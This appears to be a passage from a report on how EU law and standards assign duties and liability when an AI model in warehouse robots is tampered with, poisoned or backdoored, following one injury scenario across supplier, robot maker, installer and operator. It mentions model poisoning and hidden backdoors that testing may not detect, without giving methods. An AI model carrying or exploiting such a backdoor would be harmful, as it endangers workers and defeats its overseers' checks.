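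Section 1.1.9 of the new regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must also record any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. Section 1.2.1 requires controls to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. A dismissed technician might not count as a third party, but section 1.1.9 applies regardless of who makes the change. IBF Solutions reports that the standard EN 50742 is meant to turn section 1.1.9 into detailed requirements.

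The first of these duties covers software that is critical to the machine's compliance with the safety requirements, which leaves open whether the AI model counts. If a separate safety controller enforces the warehouse robots' speed limit, their maker could argue that the model is not critical. That argument is reasonable for speed but weak for the gripper, because a speed limit does not stop a tampered model from dropping a box on someone.

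Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, including data poisoning and model poisoning. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start that August, because standards and national authorities were not ready. AI safety components in the supply of water, heating and electricity must now comply from December 2027. If one unit of a system is lawfully on the market before then, the supplier can keep selling the same model under the old conditions until its design changes significantly.

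The same amendment exempted machinery from the AI Act's direct technical requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise the duties without removing them, but cautions that the result depends on what the Commission writes. So for about 18 months, new robots will have to meet general rules on corruption, but no machinery rule will specifically address poisoned models. Even after that, the warehouse robots may fall outside the high-risk category if the AI performs no safety function and the law requires no outside assessment of the machine.

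The Cyber Resilience Act fills part of the gap. Since September, it has required manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The same deadline applies to a severe incident that affects the product's security, such as a break-in at the server that delivers its updates.

Carmakers already have firmer duties. UN Regulation 155 requires measures that detect and prevent attacks on vehicles and preserve data for investigators. Regulation 156 requires carmakers to protect the integrity of updates. If a wireless update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The United States does not apply these regulations, so they do not bind Waymo's fleet in San Francisco.

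ISO 10218 is a voluntary standard, although a contract can make it binding. A court may also consult it when deciding what a careful robot maker would have done. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity to requirements that had dealt mainly with accidents and faults.

### Who answers for an injury

Suppose a robot arm that has been tampered with injures a warehouse worker. One company supplied the AI model, a second built the robot, a third fine-tuned the model and installed the fleet, and a fourth runs the warehouse and employs the worker.

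In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. Older robots remain under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed how far it covers software.

Under the new rules, the robot's maker is the easiest company to pursue. The worker must show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove that the maker was careless. Weak protection against tampering can itself make a product defective. The maker cannot reduce what it owes the worker because an intruder also contributed to the injury. The model's supplier can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. If the supplier gave the model away outside any commercial activity, the directive does not apply to the supplier, and only the maker that built the model into a robot is liable.

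The installer's position is less certain. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on a manufacturer's liability. It is unsettled whether fine-tuning a model on pictures of local shelves counts as a substantial modification. The answer might depend on whether the training changed how the robot behaves near people, which can be hard to establish afterwards.

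The warehouse operator's liability, as an employer and as the user of the machine, depends mainly on national law. The operator might be at fault for ignoring an update, leaving a default password in place or restarting the robots too soon. In many countries, insurance compensates injured employees regardless of fault, and some of those countries restrict lawsuits against the employer. The European Commission proposed common rules on fault in AI cases in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025, so outcomes may differ between countries.

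A manufacturer can also escape liability for a hidden backdoor if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence. The manufacturer might cite the proof that no efficient test can find certain backdoors. The worker could reply that most known backdoors are not of that kind and that the manufacturer ran no tests at all. Courts have not yet settled whether the defence covers hidden backdoors.

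Evidence may decide the case before any of these arguments matter. The Machinery Regulation will require machines to keep records of changes to their safety software for five years, but only so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance to the authorities. An injured worker will need either a court order to see the evidence or a presumption in the worker's favour. The new directive allows both under certain conditions, but neither can recover a log that someone erased while getting the robots running again.

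The companies can settle some of this by contract. The amended AI Act requires suppliers to share documents and known weaknesses with a company that turns their system into a high-risk one, unless they have ruled out that use. But this duty is in Article 25, which the Commission does not have to carry over into the Machinery Regulation. A robot maker that wants to know how a supplier trained its model, or wants help after an attack, should get the supplier to agree to this in writing before buying.
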